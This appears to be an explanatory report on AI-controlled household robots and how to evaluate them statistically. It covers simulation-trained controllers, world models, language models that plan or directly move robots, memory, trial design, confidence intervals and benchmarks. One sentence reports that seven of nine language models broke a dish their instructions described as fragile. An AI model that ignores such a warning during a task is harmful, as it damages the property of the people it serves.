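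Figure trained its System 0 controller entirely in simulation, starting with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement converted to fit the robot's joints. The network learned by trial and error to reproduce these movements in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Figure varied the conditions between environments so that the controller would not depend on one set of physical properties. The network has ten million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

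A controller trained in this way should cope with new loads and small pushes, but it has no camera and senses only the joints and body motion. The Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls a similar weakness the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot trained in simulation can perform a routine perfectly and then fall over an unexpected kerb. In Helix 02, System 1 has the cameras and would have to detect the kerb in time to change the targets for the legs.

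Helix 02 also uses cameras in the palms and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. A Figure video shows the robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, in 61 separate actions, without human help. It closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. Figure does not report how many attempts it made, so the video shows that the robot can do the task but not how often it succeeds.

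### Predicting the scene before moving

Some systems predict a whole stretch of video before they choose a movement. A network that predicts how a scene will change is called a *world model*. Zhang and colleagues describe LingBot-VA 2.0, a robot control system from the company Robbyant that includes a world model.

The method splits the choice of movement into two questions. What will the scene look like next, if the task goes well? And which movement would take the robot from the present scene to that one? In symbols,

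p(next scene, movement | history) = p(next scene | history) × p(movement | history, next scene)

For a dishwasher whose racks slide out like kitchen drawers, the system would first predict images of a drawer moving towards the robot, then work out the pull that would cause that movement.

The advantage is that learning the first answer takes only video, such as web clips of people opening kinds of dishwasher that no robot has touched. Learning the second usually takes recordings of a robot's commands, which are scarce. Zhang and colleagues reduce that need by having a network compare neighbouring moments in ordinary video and summarise the change between them in a few numbers, which stand in for the missing commands. The summary has to be short, because otherwise the network could copy the whole next image into it.

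Copying is also a problem in the prediction step. Images taken a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, so a network can score well by repeating the last one without learning how objects move. Zhang and colleagues therefore also make it predict three further stretches of video.

Video prediction should help robots with new places and objects, and with tasks that people have filmed but robots have not done. Zhang and colleagues report that their system can learn a task from 10 to 15 demonstrations and do some new tasks with none, though these results come from the developer's own tests. But even a perfect video prediction of a hand lifting a wine glass doesn't show how hard to squeeze.

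The predictions can also drift from reality. To avoid pauses, LingBot-VA 2.0 predicts the result of the current movement while the arm is still making it, then plans the next movement from that prediction. It might predict a cup in the gripper, for instance, after the real cup had slipped out. Such errors would soon build up if the system kept relying on its own predictions, so it replaces each predicted scene with real camera data when they arrive. By then, however, the robot may already have begun a movement based on the wrong scene.

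Developers also use world models as simulated environments for training other robot software. The Hindustan Times reports that the self-driving car companies Wayve and Waymo use them this way. It adds that world models perform poorly in situations outside their training data. A model that was not trained on video of honey on a tiled floor may predict that honey behaves like water.

### Language models as planners

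General language models can also plan a robot's actions while other software controls its movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces this approach to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model could list the steps for cleaning up a spill, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, but it needed separate software to pick up the rag. In 2023, Google trained a language model that could process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three commands a second. Later models of this type have mostly been smaller and faster.

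A planner should help with new tasks and loosely worded requests, because it can draw on broad everyday knowledge. Its plans can still fail once the robot starts moving around a building. In Butter-Bench, a test of 2025 language models, a robot had to leave its charging dock, find some packages, identify the one that probably held butter, and deliver it to a person who had moved. DIGITIMES reports that the best models scored about 40%, against 95% for people. One of the clues was a "keep refrigerated" label, so the test measured common sense as well as navigation.

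Newer models do better but still have clear gaps. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested several language models, including some that Anthropic makes. In one set of eleven simulated tests, which included mazes, searches and a room with invisible walls, a model steered a four-legged robot by setting its speed and direction, while separate software moved the legs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Models still failed at tasks that required remembering the layout of a space or tracking their own position in it.

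Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise a vision-language-action model that was moving an arm. The supervisor could accept or overrule a proposed movement. On average, the arm did worse with a supervisor than without one, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest supervisors improved results on tasks that the arm's own model could not do alone. A language model therefore seems most useful for the unfamiliar parts of a chore, and can do harm by interfering with the rest.

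### Language models that move the robot themselves

Until recently, general language models were very poor at controlling a robot without such help. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues had them directly control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models received images and readings from the gripper after each movement, and completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. *Understanding Robots* compares this with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model, on the same benchmark.

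Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can use a computer as well as write. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding Robots, the painting was astonishingly good after five rounds. Other people posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers and driving a car around a car park.

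Videos chosen by enthusiasts are weak evidence, but some measurements exist. Robocurve, an independent tester of robots, tested language models on one very simple task, putting a block in a bowl. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% for Astra.

Speed is the main obstacle. Astra pauses for several seconds between movements, and Haoxiang You, a Yale doctoral student, told Understanding Robots that "currently it's not very useful". In a Robocurve test, another general model, Claude Opus 5, took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised model took seven seconds. Berman and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by pausing the simulation while the models computed. They estimate that real-time control of a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, but the models managed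 fewer than one.

Better software between the model and the arm can recover some of this time. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports another Robocurve experiment, in which Astra had to make robot arms stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, in a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. The limit proposed for household chores is ten times as long as a person takes. If a person needs ten seconds for the bottles, the limit would be 100 seconds, and even the improved version would fail.

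The widest test so far is a simulation that the company Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to control a virtual humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each task and could save instructions for itself. The scored attempts then used changed layouts and lighting, so the simulation tests how models handle new surroundings more than new tasks.

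The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models could steer through a warehouse without moving the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher attempts, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Gripping remained difficult throughout, and the robot got boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between its palms. In a separate experiment with a dish the instructions described as fragile, seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

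Direct control by a language model should help most with unfamiliar tasks that are slow, tolerate mistakes and allow several attempts, such as painting. Much of the recent progress may come from models improving more with practice. In simple balancing and ball-control tasks, Berman and colleagues found that newer models were mostly no better than older ones on the first attempt, but improved much more on later attempts. A robot carrying a wine glass in an unfamiliar flat may get only one attempt.

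Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could come to handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because a model of Astra's size reacts slowly and is too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small model on board in case its internet connection failed. Both could be right for different jobs, since a robot could wait ten seconds for advice on whether to throw out an unlabelled box, but not for advice on how to catch itself when it trips.

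### Remembering what happened in the other room

A robot that moves a load of cups from the bedroom to the kitchen has to remember things its cameras no longer show. π0.7 can take in up to six earlier images from each camera, one second apart. With these, a robot can notice that a grasp has just failed or that a hand has covered the cup. But at half a metre a second, it needs 20 seconds to travel ten metres, and by then no image of the bedroom is left. It can't tell from the images whether it took the last cup or left one on the windowsill. It may go back to a bedroom with no cups left, or start loading the dishwasher again after finishing the job.

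Keeping every image from ten minutes of work would mean processing 2,400 of them, with four cameras each recording one image a second, against 24 for the last six seconds. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), a system that combines short-term and long-term memory and which the company says allows complex tasks of more than ten minutes. π0.7 uses MEM's method of compressing earlier images, so that six seconds of history take up no more room in the backbone than a single image. For longer periods, the network that chooses the next subtask can use a written list of the subtasks so far, such as "pick up the cup" and "go to the kitchen", which takes up far less space than video.

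LingBot-VA 2.0 also keeps a written history of all completed steps. About twice a second, its planner checks this history, the overall goal and three images from the last two seconds, then either continues with the current step or moves to the next.

Memory of this kind should help with long chores in new places, and with events that interrupt a chore, such as a person asking the robot to move out of the way. It fails when the record is wrong, for example when a cup rolls out of the rack but the written history still lists it as loaded. A list of steps also doesn't record where things are. The entry "Picked up a cup in the bedroom" gives no position for the bedroom or for a second cup on the windowsill. The robot could get those positions from the kind of map that older navigation systems build, if it marked the second cup on the map before leaving the room.

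## How many trials are needed, and how to count human help

Suppose a developer gives a robot a map to go with its written list of steps, and wants to know whether it now leaves fewer cups in the bedroom. The developer has to run the robot many times with the map and many times without it, because the same robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Each scored attempt from a set starting state is a *trial*. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting, partly because a person has to put everything back after each one. With so few trials, luck or a careless procedure can easily produce a difference that looks like progress.

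### Running a fair trial

The tester should start by writing down what counts as success. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of the three of them who watched, two called it a failure and one called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write a rule covering the whole job, including where the cup ends up, and that someone else apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

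The rule should also list what the robot must not do. In a simulated trial that Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) describe in *RoboLab*, a robot received full credit even though it had also put an orange in the bin without being asked. Their software therefore records wrong objects, drops and collisions separately from success.

The second step is to keep the test places and objects away from everyone who trains the robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) adds that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of trials. A hundred grasps of one new cup, for example, mostly show how well the robot grasps that cup.

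Third, the tester draws the starting states at random and uses the same ones for every system being compared. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding programs, which succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one program had happened to get more of the easy positions, it would have looked much better than the other.

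The person scoring the trials should not know which program is running. The programs should take turns within one session, because conditions in a laboratory can change without anyone noticing. One of the shirt-folding programs succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after staff reorganised the lab it failed in all eight trials from the same starting positions. If nothing relevant had changed, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about one in 4,000. A developer who tested the old program before the reorganisation and the new one afterwards would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

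Fifth, the developer fixes the model's version and settings, and any later change starts a new test. The tester then runs the planned number of trials and reports every one, including any that were abandoned and why. Leaving some out can greatly change the result. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has about a 21% chance of succeeding in 18 or more of 20 trials. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best run, the chance of reporting a success rate of at least 90% rises to about 68%.

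### What 18 successes in 20 trials can show

The true success rate is the share of trials that a robot would complete if the test went on for ever. A short test gives only a range of plausible values for it, known as a *confidence interval*. One good way to calculate it is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of successes, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. For 18 successes in 20 trials, p is 0.9 and the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

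The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends the Wilson interval or a similar exact method for rates near 0 or 100%.

The interval narrows slowly as trials accumulate:

| Successes | Trials | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 60% to 98% |
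| 18 | 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 | 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 270 | 300 | 86% to 93% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many trials. Intervals are wider still for success rates near 50%, where Yang and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 30 points either way for ten trials and 10 points for 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real trials. Sunday's laundry result, 778 successful folds in 785 attempts, has an interval of 98.2% to 99.6%, so the company ran enough folds to support a claim of 98% but not quite enough for 99%.

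The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how many trials are needed to test a very reliable robot. If a robot fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failure in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing a success rate above 99.9% with the same confidence takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or 500 hours at ten minutes per trial. If one failure occurs, showing a success rate above 99% takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

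Simulation can modestly reduce the number of real trials needed. The tester runs the same starting states in reality and in simulation, measures how far the simulation is off, and corrects a much larger set of simulated trials by that amount. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval from the combined results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one method of this kind saved up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agreed closely, and none when they didn't.

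### Ten trials in one home are worth less than ten homes

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but trials in the same home are not, because a single problem, such as a dark kitchen floor, can cause every failure there.

Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ, between trials in the same home. A value of 0 means that the home makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that every trial in a home has the same result. A correlation of 0.2 would arise if, for example, a robot succeeded 97% of the time in four homes out of five and 63% of the time in the fifth. With m trials in each home, the number of independent trials that the test is worth is

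total trials / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

For 300 trials spread over 30 homes, m is 10 and the result is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107. If the robot succeeds in 270 of the 300 trials, the plausible range for its success rate widens from 86–93% to about 83–94%.

More trials in the same homes help very little. Running 100 trials in each of the 30 homes gives 3,000 trials that are worth only 144 independent ones, and no number of trials in those homes could bring the total above 150. One trial in each of 300 homes is worth the full 300. A tester who wants to support a 99% success rate could run three chores in each of 150 homes, the number proposed earlier for unsupervised work. Those 450 trials are worth about 321, slightly more than the 300 that the rule of three requires. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and a tester should estimate it from the results. *Physical AI* says more generally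 that testing more sites may be the better use of effort when sites vary most.

The same problem arises when a robot works without a break. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated industrial tasks, includes tests in which each job begins in whatever state the previous one left. A part that falls on the floor in the second job may spoil the third and fourth. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends treating the whole run as one observation, or correcting for the dependence between jobs, and warns that the usual corrections are unreliable with only a few runs.

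### How errors build up in a long task

A robot that completes each step of a 20-step chore with probability 0.99 completes the whole chore about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, the figure falls to about 36%. To finish 90% of 20-step chores, a robot needs about 99.5% reliability at each step, and to finish 99% it needs about 99.95%.

Figure's video of a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher contained 61 separate actions. A robot that was 99% reliable at each action would complete all 61 without a mistake about 54% of the time, so a robot that fails nearly half its attempts could still produce one clean video.

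In practice, some steps are harder than others. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded each stage of a pancake task. One program picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 trials, but then picked up the pancake in only five and completed the task in four. An average reliability per step would not show that nearly all the failures came from picking up the pancake.

Testing steps one at a time also saves less effort than it seems to. By the rule of three, supporting a 99.95% success rate per step takes 6,000 steps without a failure. Running 300 complete chores of 20 steps each takes the same number of steps and would also test the links between them.

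### Comparing two systems without wasting trials

Comparing two robots takes more trials than measuring one robot's success rate, because both results are uncertain. *Physical AI* warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. If two identical robots with a true success rate of 65% were each tested 20 times, their results would differ by at least 10 percentage points in about 60% of such comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 70%, a tester would need about 350 trials of each robot.

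Large differences take fewer trials to detect. In the bottle experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with better ones. The plausible ranges for the two rates overlap slightly (24–76% and 72–100%), but if the five failures had been spread at random across the 20 attempts, all five would have landed in the same group only about 3% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

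Snyder and colleagues explain that running another ten trials after an unclear result and then testing again is a form of *p-hacking*, which invalidates an ordinary statistical test. Run once, such a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equal systems. If the tester checks at five points as the results come in and stops at the first apparent difference, the chance rises to about 14%.

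A *sequential test* allows the tester to look after every trial, because it demands stronger evidence from the start. Snyder and colleagues' own version, STEP, works on plain success or failure and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. A later method, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe how it works:

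1. The tester sets an error limit, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. The score starts at 1.
2. The old and new systems each attempt the task, and each attempt earns between 0 and 1.
3. The software multiplies the score by 1 + ξ·(new result − old result), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that it chooses from earlier trials only.
4. If the score reaches 1 divided by the error limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%, the tester stops and declares the new system better. If the trials run out first, the test gives no verdict.

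If ξ stays at 0.5, the score grows by half whenever only the new robot succeeds and halves whenever only the old one does. A tie leaves the score unchanged. Eight wins for the new robot and no losses would bring the score to about 26 and end the test.

If the new robot is no better than the old one, the score, like a gambler's money in a fair game, doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most one in 20, however often the tester checks it.

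Partial credit reduces the number of trials needed because a pair of trials in which both robots fail can still count as evidence. If the new robot completes 80% of a task before failing and the old one 30%, the score rises by a quarter. In tests on existing data, including more than 4,500 real trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that recorded only success or failure. These are best cases, and comparing two nearly equal systems can still use up the whole trial budget. A robot that gets further on average may finish less often, so a test of a claim about household robots should still compare finished chores.

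### The Toyota Research Institute study

Much of this advice comes from the Toyota Research Institute, whose staff also applied it on a large scale. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, asked whether a robot does better at a task if it has first learned many others. They trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated trials. The robots were pairs of arms at a table, so the study doesn't cover driving through a building or working in homes.

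The team compared a model trained from scratch on one task, the many-task model without further training, and the many-task model fine-tuned on that task. Each model had 50 real or about 200 simulated trials per task and condition. In the real trials, all the models attempted the same starting scene, in random order, before the operator set up the next one. To rebuild a scene, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it. The operator did not know which model was running.

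People other than the operators checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of those. Errors at that rate matter little when success rates are around 50%. But to support a claim of 99% success, somebody would have to check every trial on video, because scoring errors would outnumber the robot's failures.

The fine-tuned model did better on average than the model trained from scratch, in both real and simulated tests. On simulated tasks from its many-task training, it was clearly ahead in 3 of 16 under familiar conditions and in 10 of 16 when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. It also needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. In a real test of setting a breakfast table, the model trained from scratch never finished, and a fine-tuned model got further with only 15% of the demonstrations.

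For a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar home without retraining, the results of the many-task model before fine-tuning matter more, and they were mixed. In eight comparisons on real tasks from its training, it performed no differently from the model trained from scratch in five and worse in three. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that its small language component made it poor at following instructions, and report promising early signs from larger models.

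The study is also useful because the team disclosed its problems. After the tests, they found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating every trial would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in simulation, where it was small under familiar conditions and somewhat larger under changed ones. They also trained each model only once, so chance variation in training could explain part of any difference between models.

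Timing was another problem, because simulated trials ended at a fixed limit while an operator decided when to end the real ones. The robot succeeded more often at turning a mug the right way up in the real trials, but this advantage disappeared when the team applied the simulation's time limit to the real recordings.

Barreiros and colleagues conclude that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Their project page notes that 50 trials usually leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, too wide to detect any but the largest improvements. They have since published the results of nearly every trial in the study (2026) so that others can redo the analysis.

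A second Toyota study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* by Lin, Arora and colleagues, used the same statistical approach on 89 models, with 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Adding pictures paired with text and recordings from other types of robot to the training data improved performance on unseen tasks. Training the model to predict movements as strings of symbols, a technique that Physical Intelligence also uses, brought no statistically significant benefit. The technique may still help in other models, but a developer who compared versions with and without it over ten trials each could easily have reported a gain by chance.

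### How human help hides in results

Even a large, blind test can overstate a robot's ability if people do part of its work. The most obvious example is remote control. A video of a robot folding towels looks the same whether software or a person in another room is moving the arms. A company should therefore state who or what was in control at each moment.

Resets are harder to spot because they happen between trials. If a person untangles the shirt and returns it to the table after each attempt, the robot never has to deal with the mess it made, as it would in a home. A robot that scores 90% with resets could do much worse over a full day without them. The reset-free tests in *HolidayFactory 1.0* are one way to check this.

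Videos can also mislead through selection and editing. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of producing at least one successful take in 22 attempts. Speeding up the film hides hesitation, and a cut can remove a failed grasp or a helping hand. Toyota states on its project page that its videos play at normal speed, and every company could do the same.

Retries can be legitimate. A robot that drops a cup on the worktop, notices and picks it up again is doing what it should, and the extra time will lower its measured speed. But if a person restarts the task after a failure and the tester counts only the last attempt, the reported success rate will be higher than the robot's rate without help. If attempts were independent, a robot with a 60% success rate would score 84% with up to one restart and 94% with up to two.

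Spoken coaching can be the most misleading form of help because nobody touches the robot. Someone who says "a little to the left" has spotted the error and worked out the correction. When Physical Intelligence had a person talk its robot through using an air fryer, the robot carried out the person's plan. Coaching can be a sensible way to teach a robot, but a test of unaided performance has to count each instruction as help.

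An *intervention* is any act by which a person rescues, corrects or takes over from a robot during a task. The following rules for counting interventions are a proposal based on these cases.

| What the person does | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Steers the robot, in the room or remotely | One intervention each time, plus the minutes it lasts |
| Stops the robot for safety | One intervention, even if the robot might have recovered |
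| Moves an object or opens a door for the robot | One intervention |
| Gives spoken advice after the first instruction | One intervention for each piece of advice, except an answer to a question that the rules allow |
| Restarts the task or the software | One intervention, and the first attempt stays on record as a failure |
| Tidies up between trials | No intervention, but report the minutes per trial |
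| Watches without acting | No intervention, but report how many people watched how many robots |

Any intervention fails the attempt under the proposed pass marks, but a buyer can use a separate count of interventions to see how much work the robot leaves for people.

### What to report besides the success rate

The first addition is interventions per hour of work, excluding time spent charging or waiting. A robot that needs help ten times in 40 hours has a rate of 0.25 an hour, or one every 4 hours. If the interventions are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 2.2 hours to one every 8.3 hours. The rule of three also applies here, so a robot has to work for 300 hours without an intervention to support a claim of less than one per 100 hours.

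The rate does not measure how long the help lasts. One robot may need a push once an hour and another may need an operator once an hour for 25 minutes, yet both have a rate of one. A company should also publish the minutes of human work per hour of robot work.

Time between failures covers mistakes that nobody corrects. A robot that puts every cup upright in the dishwasher might work all week without an intervention, because the owner doesn't find the dirty water until later. To measure time between failures, the tester has to inspect the finished work, record each failure and divide the working hours by the number of failures. Publishing the time of each failure also helps, because ten failures in one afternoon are more likely to share a single cause than ten spread over a month.

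The proposed time limits are based on the robot's speed compared with a person's. The robot's time should be measured from the instruction to the finished job, including pauses and retries. The comparison should also include the time people spend fixing failures. Suppose a chore takes the owner four minutes and the robot fails one time in five. If fixing a failure takes five minutes, the owner spends an average of one minute per chore on failures and saves three. If it takes 20 minutes, because the robot has dropped a glass into a drawer of cutlery, the average is four minutes and the robot saves the owner no time.

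## Simulated benchmarks and shared real-world tests

Few developers can afford to test a robot in 150 homes, and companies that test in different homes can't compare their results. Researchers therefore build *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Some exist only in simulation, where a thousand trials cost little. Others use real robots, either in several laboratories or at a competition.

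The same model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, trained π0.5, a model that Physical Intelligence released in 2025, on two benchmarks. It completed 83% of its trials in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulation of two-armed tasks, and 13% on a set of real tabletop tasks. To interpret such scores, readers need to know what the testers *held out* (kept back from training), whether the robot had to finish the task to score, and how much the model had trained on the same tasks.

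### Passing a test by memorising it

A test might place a mug in roughly the same spot on the same table in every trial and always use the instruction to put it on the plate. A model can pass by repeating the movement from its training, without using the instruction. If the tester then asks for the spoon, the arm may still go to where the mug used to be.

Yang and colleagues raise this objection to LIBERO, a popular simulated set of tabletop tasks, because developers often train and test on it in nearly identical scenes. Sedlacek and colleagues add that models quickly *saturate* benchmarks of this type, meaning that scores get too close to the top to separate good models from mediocre ones. In 2025 another group released LIBERO-PRO, a variant meant to test more than memorisation. Yang and colleagues write that the low success rates in their own tests match what that group observed when models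 were tested outside their training conditions.

The effect is easiest to see when testers measure familiar and unfamiliar conditions side by side. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Mobile ManiBench*, using a simulated wheeled robot that had to open, pull or pick up things such as laptops, cabinets and carts. The table gives the share of trials it completed.

| | Scenes used in training | New scenes |
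|---|---|---|
| Objects used in training | 59.6% | 51.3% |
| New objects | 39.2% | 28.2% |

New objects lowered the robot's success rate more than new scenes did. If the two losses were independent, the robot would have completed about 34% of trials with both changed, but it completed slightly fewer. A company that reported only the first figure would make the robot look more than twice as capable in an unfamiliar place as it was.

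Those figures come from the hardest part of the benchmark. The full version, MobileManiBench, has 630 objects, 100 scenes and two further skills, closing and pushing. Wang and colleagues reserved 124 objects and 20 scenes for testing. The best result, from 2026, is from their own model, which completed 56.7% of trials with a two-fingered gripper and 57.3% with a jointed hand. It succeeded in at least 85% of pushing trials but no more than about 40% of picking-up trials.

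The new objects belong to familiar categories, so the robot may face a laptop it hasn't seen before but not an entirely new type of object. It also has little driving to do. In the set-up used to generate the training data, the robot started within about two metres of the object, roughly facing it, and a typical recorded movement lasted about five seconds. MobileManiBench therefore tests reaching for nearby objects with the help of wheels, but not finding them in a flat.

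Comparisons between models need the same care. On the hard tasks, Wang and colleagues report that their model scored 28.2% and π0.5 scored 18.8%, but their model also had depth cameras. When they gave it only the kinds of input that π0.5 uses, it scored 14.9%. Its lead probably came from the depth measurements rather than a better model.

### 2,500 simulated kitchens

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the kitchen benchmarks. Of its 365 tasks, 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning a knob, and 300 need several in sequence. The robot has to drive in 220 of the tasks. The 2,500 training kitchens combine 50 floor plans, copied from real American homes on the property site Zillow, with 50 sets of appliances and finishes, so they vary less than their number suggests.

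Nasiriany and colleagues held out for testing ten kitchens with different layouts, appliances and textures, and 16 of the multi-step tasks. A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the task. The table shows their results for GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia robot model that did best of the four they compared.

| Tasks | Training kitchens, no extra practice | New kitchens, no extra practice | New kitchens, 500 demonstrations per task |
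|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 43.0% | 41.9% | 68.5% |
| Several steps, included in training | 9.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Several steps, absent from training | 4.4% | 0.2% | 42.1% |

The best published score for unseen tasks is thus 4.4%, from March 2026, and the robot achieved it in kitchens from its training set. In new kitchens it almost never finished a multi-step task. The first two columns aren't exactly comparable, because the model in the second column had also trained on computer-generated demonstrations of uneven quality. But both show the same gap between single skills and whole chores. Much of that gap may come from failures compounding across steps, since a robot that succeeds at 43% of single steps would finish only about 8% of three-step tasks.

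The last column gives scores after 500 demonstrations of each task, so it measures how well the model learns chores it has been taught, not how well it handles unseen ones. Broad earlier training still helped. A model with it needed about a third as many demonstrations to reach the same success rate as a model without it.

Nasiriany and colleagues also trained one model in four phases, starting with single skills and moving on to progressively longer tasks. Its success rate on the single skills fell from 41.5% after the first phase to 10.6% after the last. A household robot that learned to cook in this way might get worse at opening the fridge, unless its developer kept training it on the old tasks.

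The BEHAVIOR household challenge draws on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of 1,000 everyday activities that, unlike RoboCasa365, extends beyond kitchens. It includes 9,318 objects, 50 scenes and 10,000 recorded demonstrations, according to Wang and colleagues. However, Yang and colleagues report that developers usually train and test on BEHAVIOR-1K in the same simulated environments. Before treating a score as evidence about unfamiliar homes, readers should check that the testers kept some scenes out of training.

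### Testing models trained on real robots

Two benchmarks, RoboLab-120 and REALM, prevent models from memorising a simulation by never training them in it. The models learn from DROID, a public collection of about 76,000 recordings from 564 real scenes, all made with the same type of robot arm. The testers then run the models on a simulated copy of that arm.

RoboLab-120 has 120 tasks in which the arm picks things up and puts them somewhere, with ten trials each. π0.5 did best of the five models in the July 2026 paper, completing 28.0% of its trials. Yang and colleagues also give partial credit for each object grasped, moved and released. On the hardest tasks, π0.5 completed only 13.5% of trials but earned an average of 0.44 out of 1, which suggests that it often got partway through a task before failing.

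The score varies widely by type of task. The same model completed 66% of trials that involved counting and 10% of those that depended on knowing how an object is held or used. When Yang and colleagues made the instructions vaguer without changing the scenes or goals, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%.

They then varied the conditions in two very simple tasks, including putting a banana in a bowl. New lighting barely affected π0.5, which still succeeded in 90% or more of trials. Spreading the objects' starting positions by up to 30 cm cut its success rate to 62.5%, and shifting the arm's wrist camera cut it to 60%.

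28.0% is probably no longer the highest score. π0-FAST, another Physical Intelligence model, came second in the paper but ranks 18th on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard.

REALM is better suited to finding out why a model fails. Sedlacek and colleagues start from ten ordinary tasks, then make one of 15 controlled changes, such as adding clutter, moving the object, rewording the instruction or making the object heavier. They ran each model about 4,000 times, with 25 trials for each combination of task and condition. To measure the effect of a change, they compare the robot's average progress r, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its progress under the default conditions:

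effect = √(average of (r with the change − r without it)²)

where the average covers all models and tasks. Squaring the differences stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If a new camera angle raises progress by 0.1 on one task and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the average change is zero, but the effect is 0.1.

Giving the model an object it had never handled had the largest effect, followed by moving the object and adding clutter. Blur and lighting had the smallest effects. MobileManiBench and RoboLab gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring because different teams built them with different tasks. Demonstrations in several differently decorated rooms are therefore weaker evidence for the claim about household robots than demonstrations with unfamiliar objects.

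Of the three models in REALM's 2025 results, π0-FAST made the most progress under every condition and had the highest success rate in nine of the ten tasks. Physical Intelligence and Nvidia have newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best robots perform now. The two Physical Intelligence models averaged about 20 seconds on these short tasks, and GR00T N1.5 averaged about 30.

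### How well simulation matches reality

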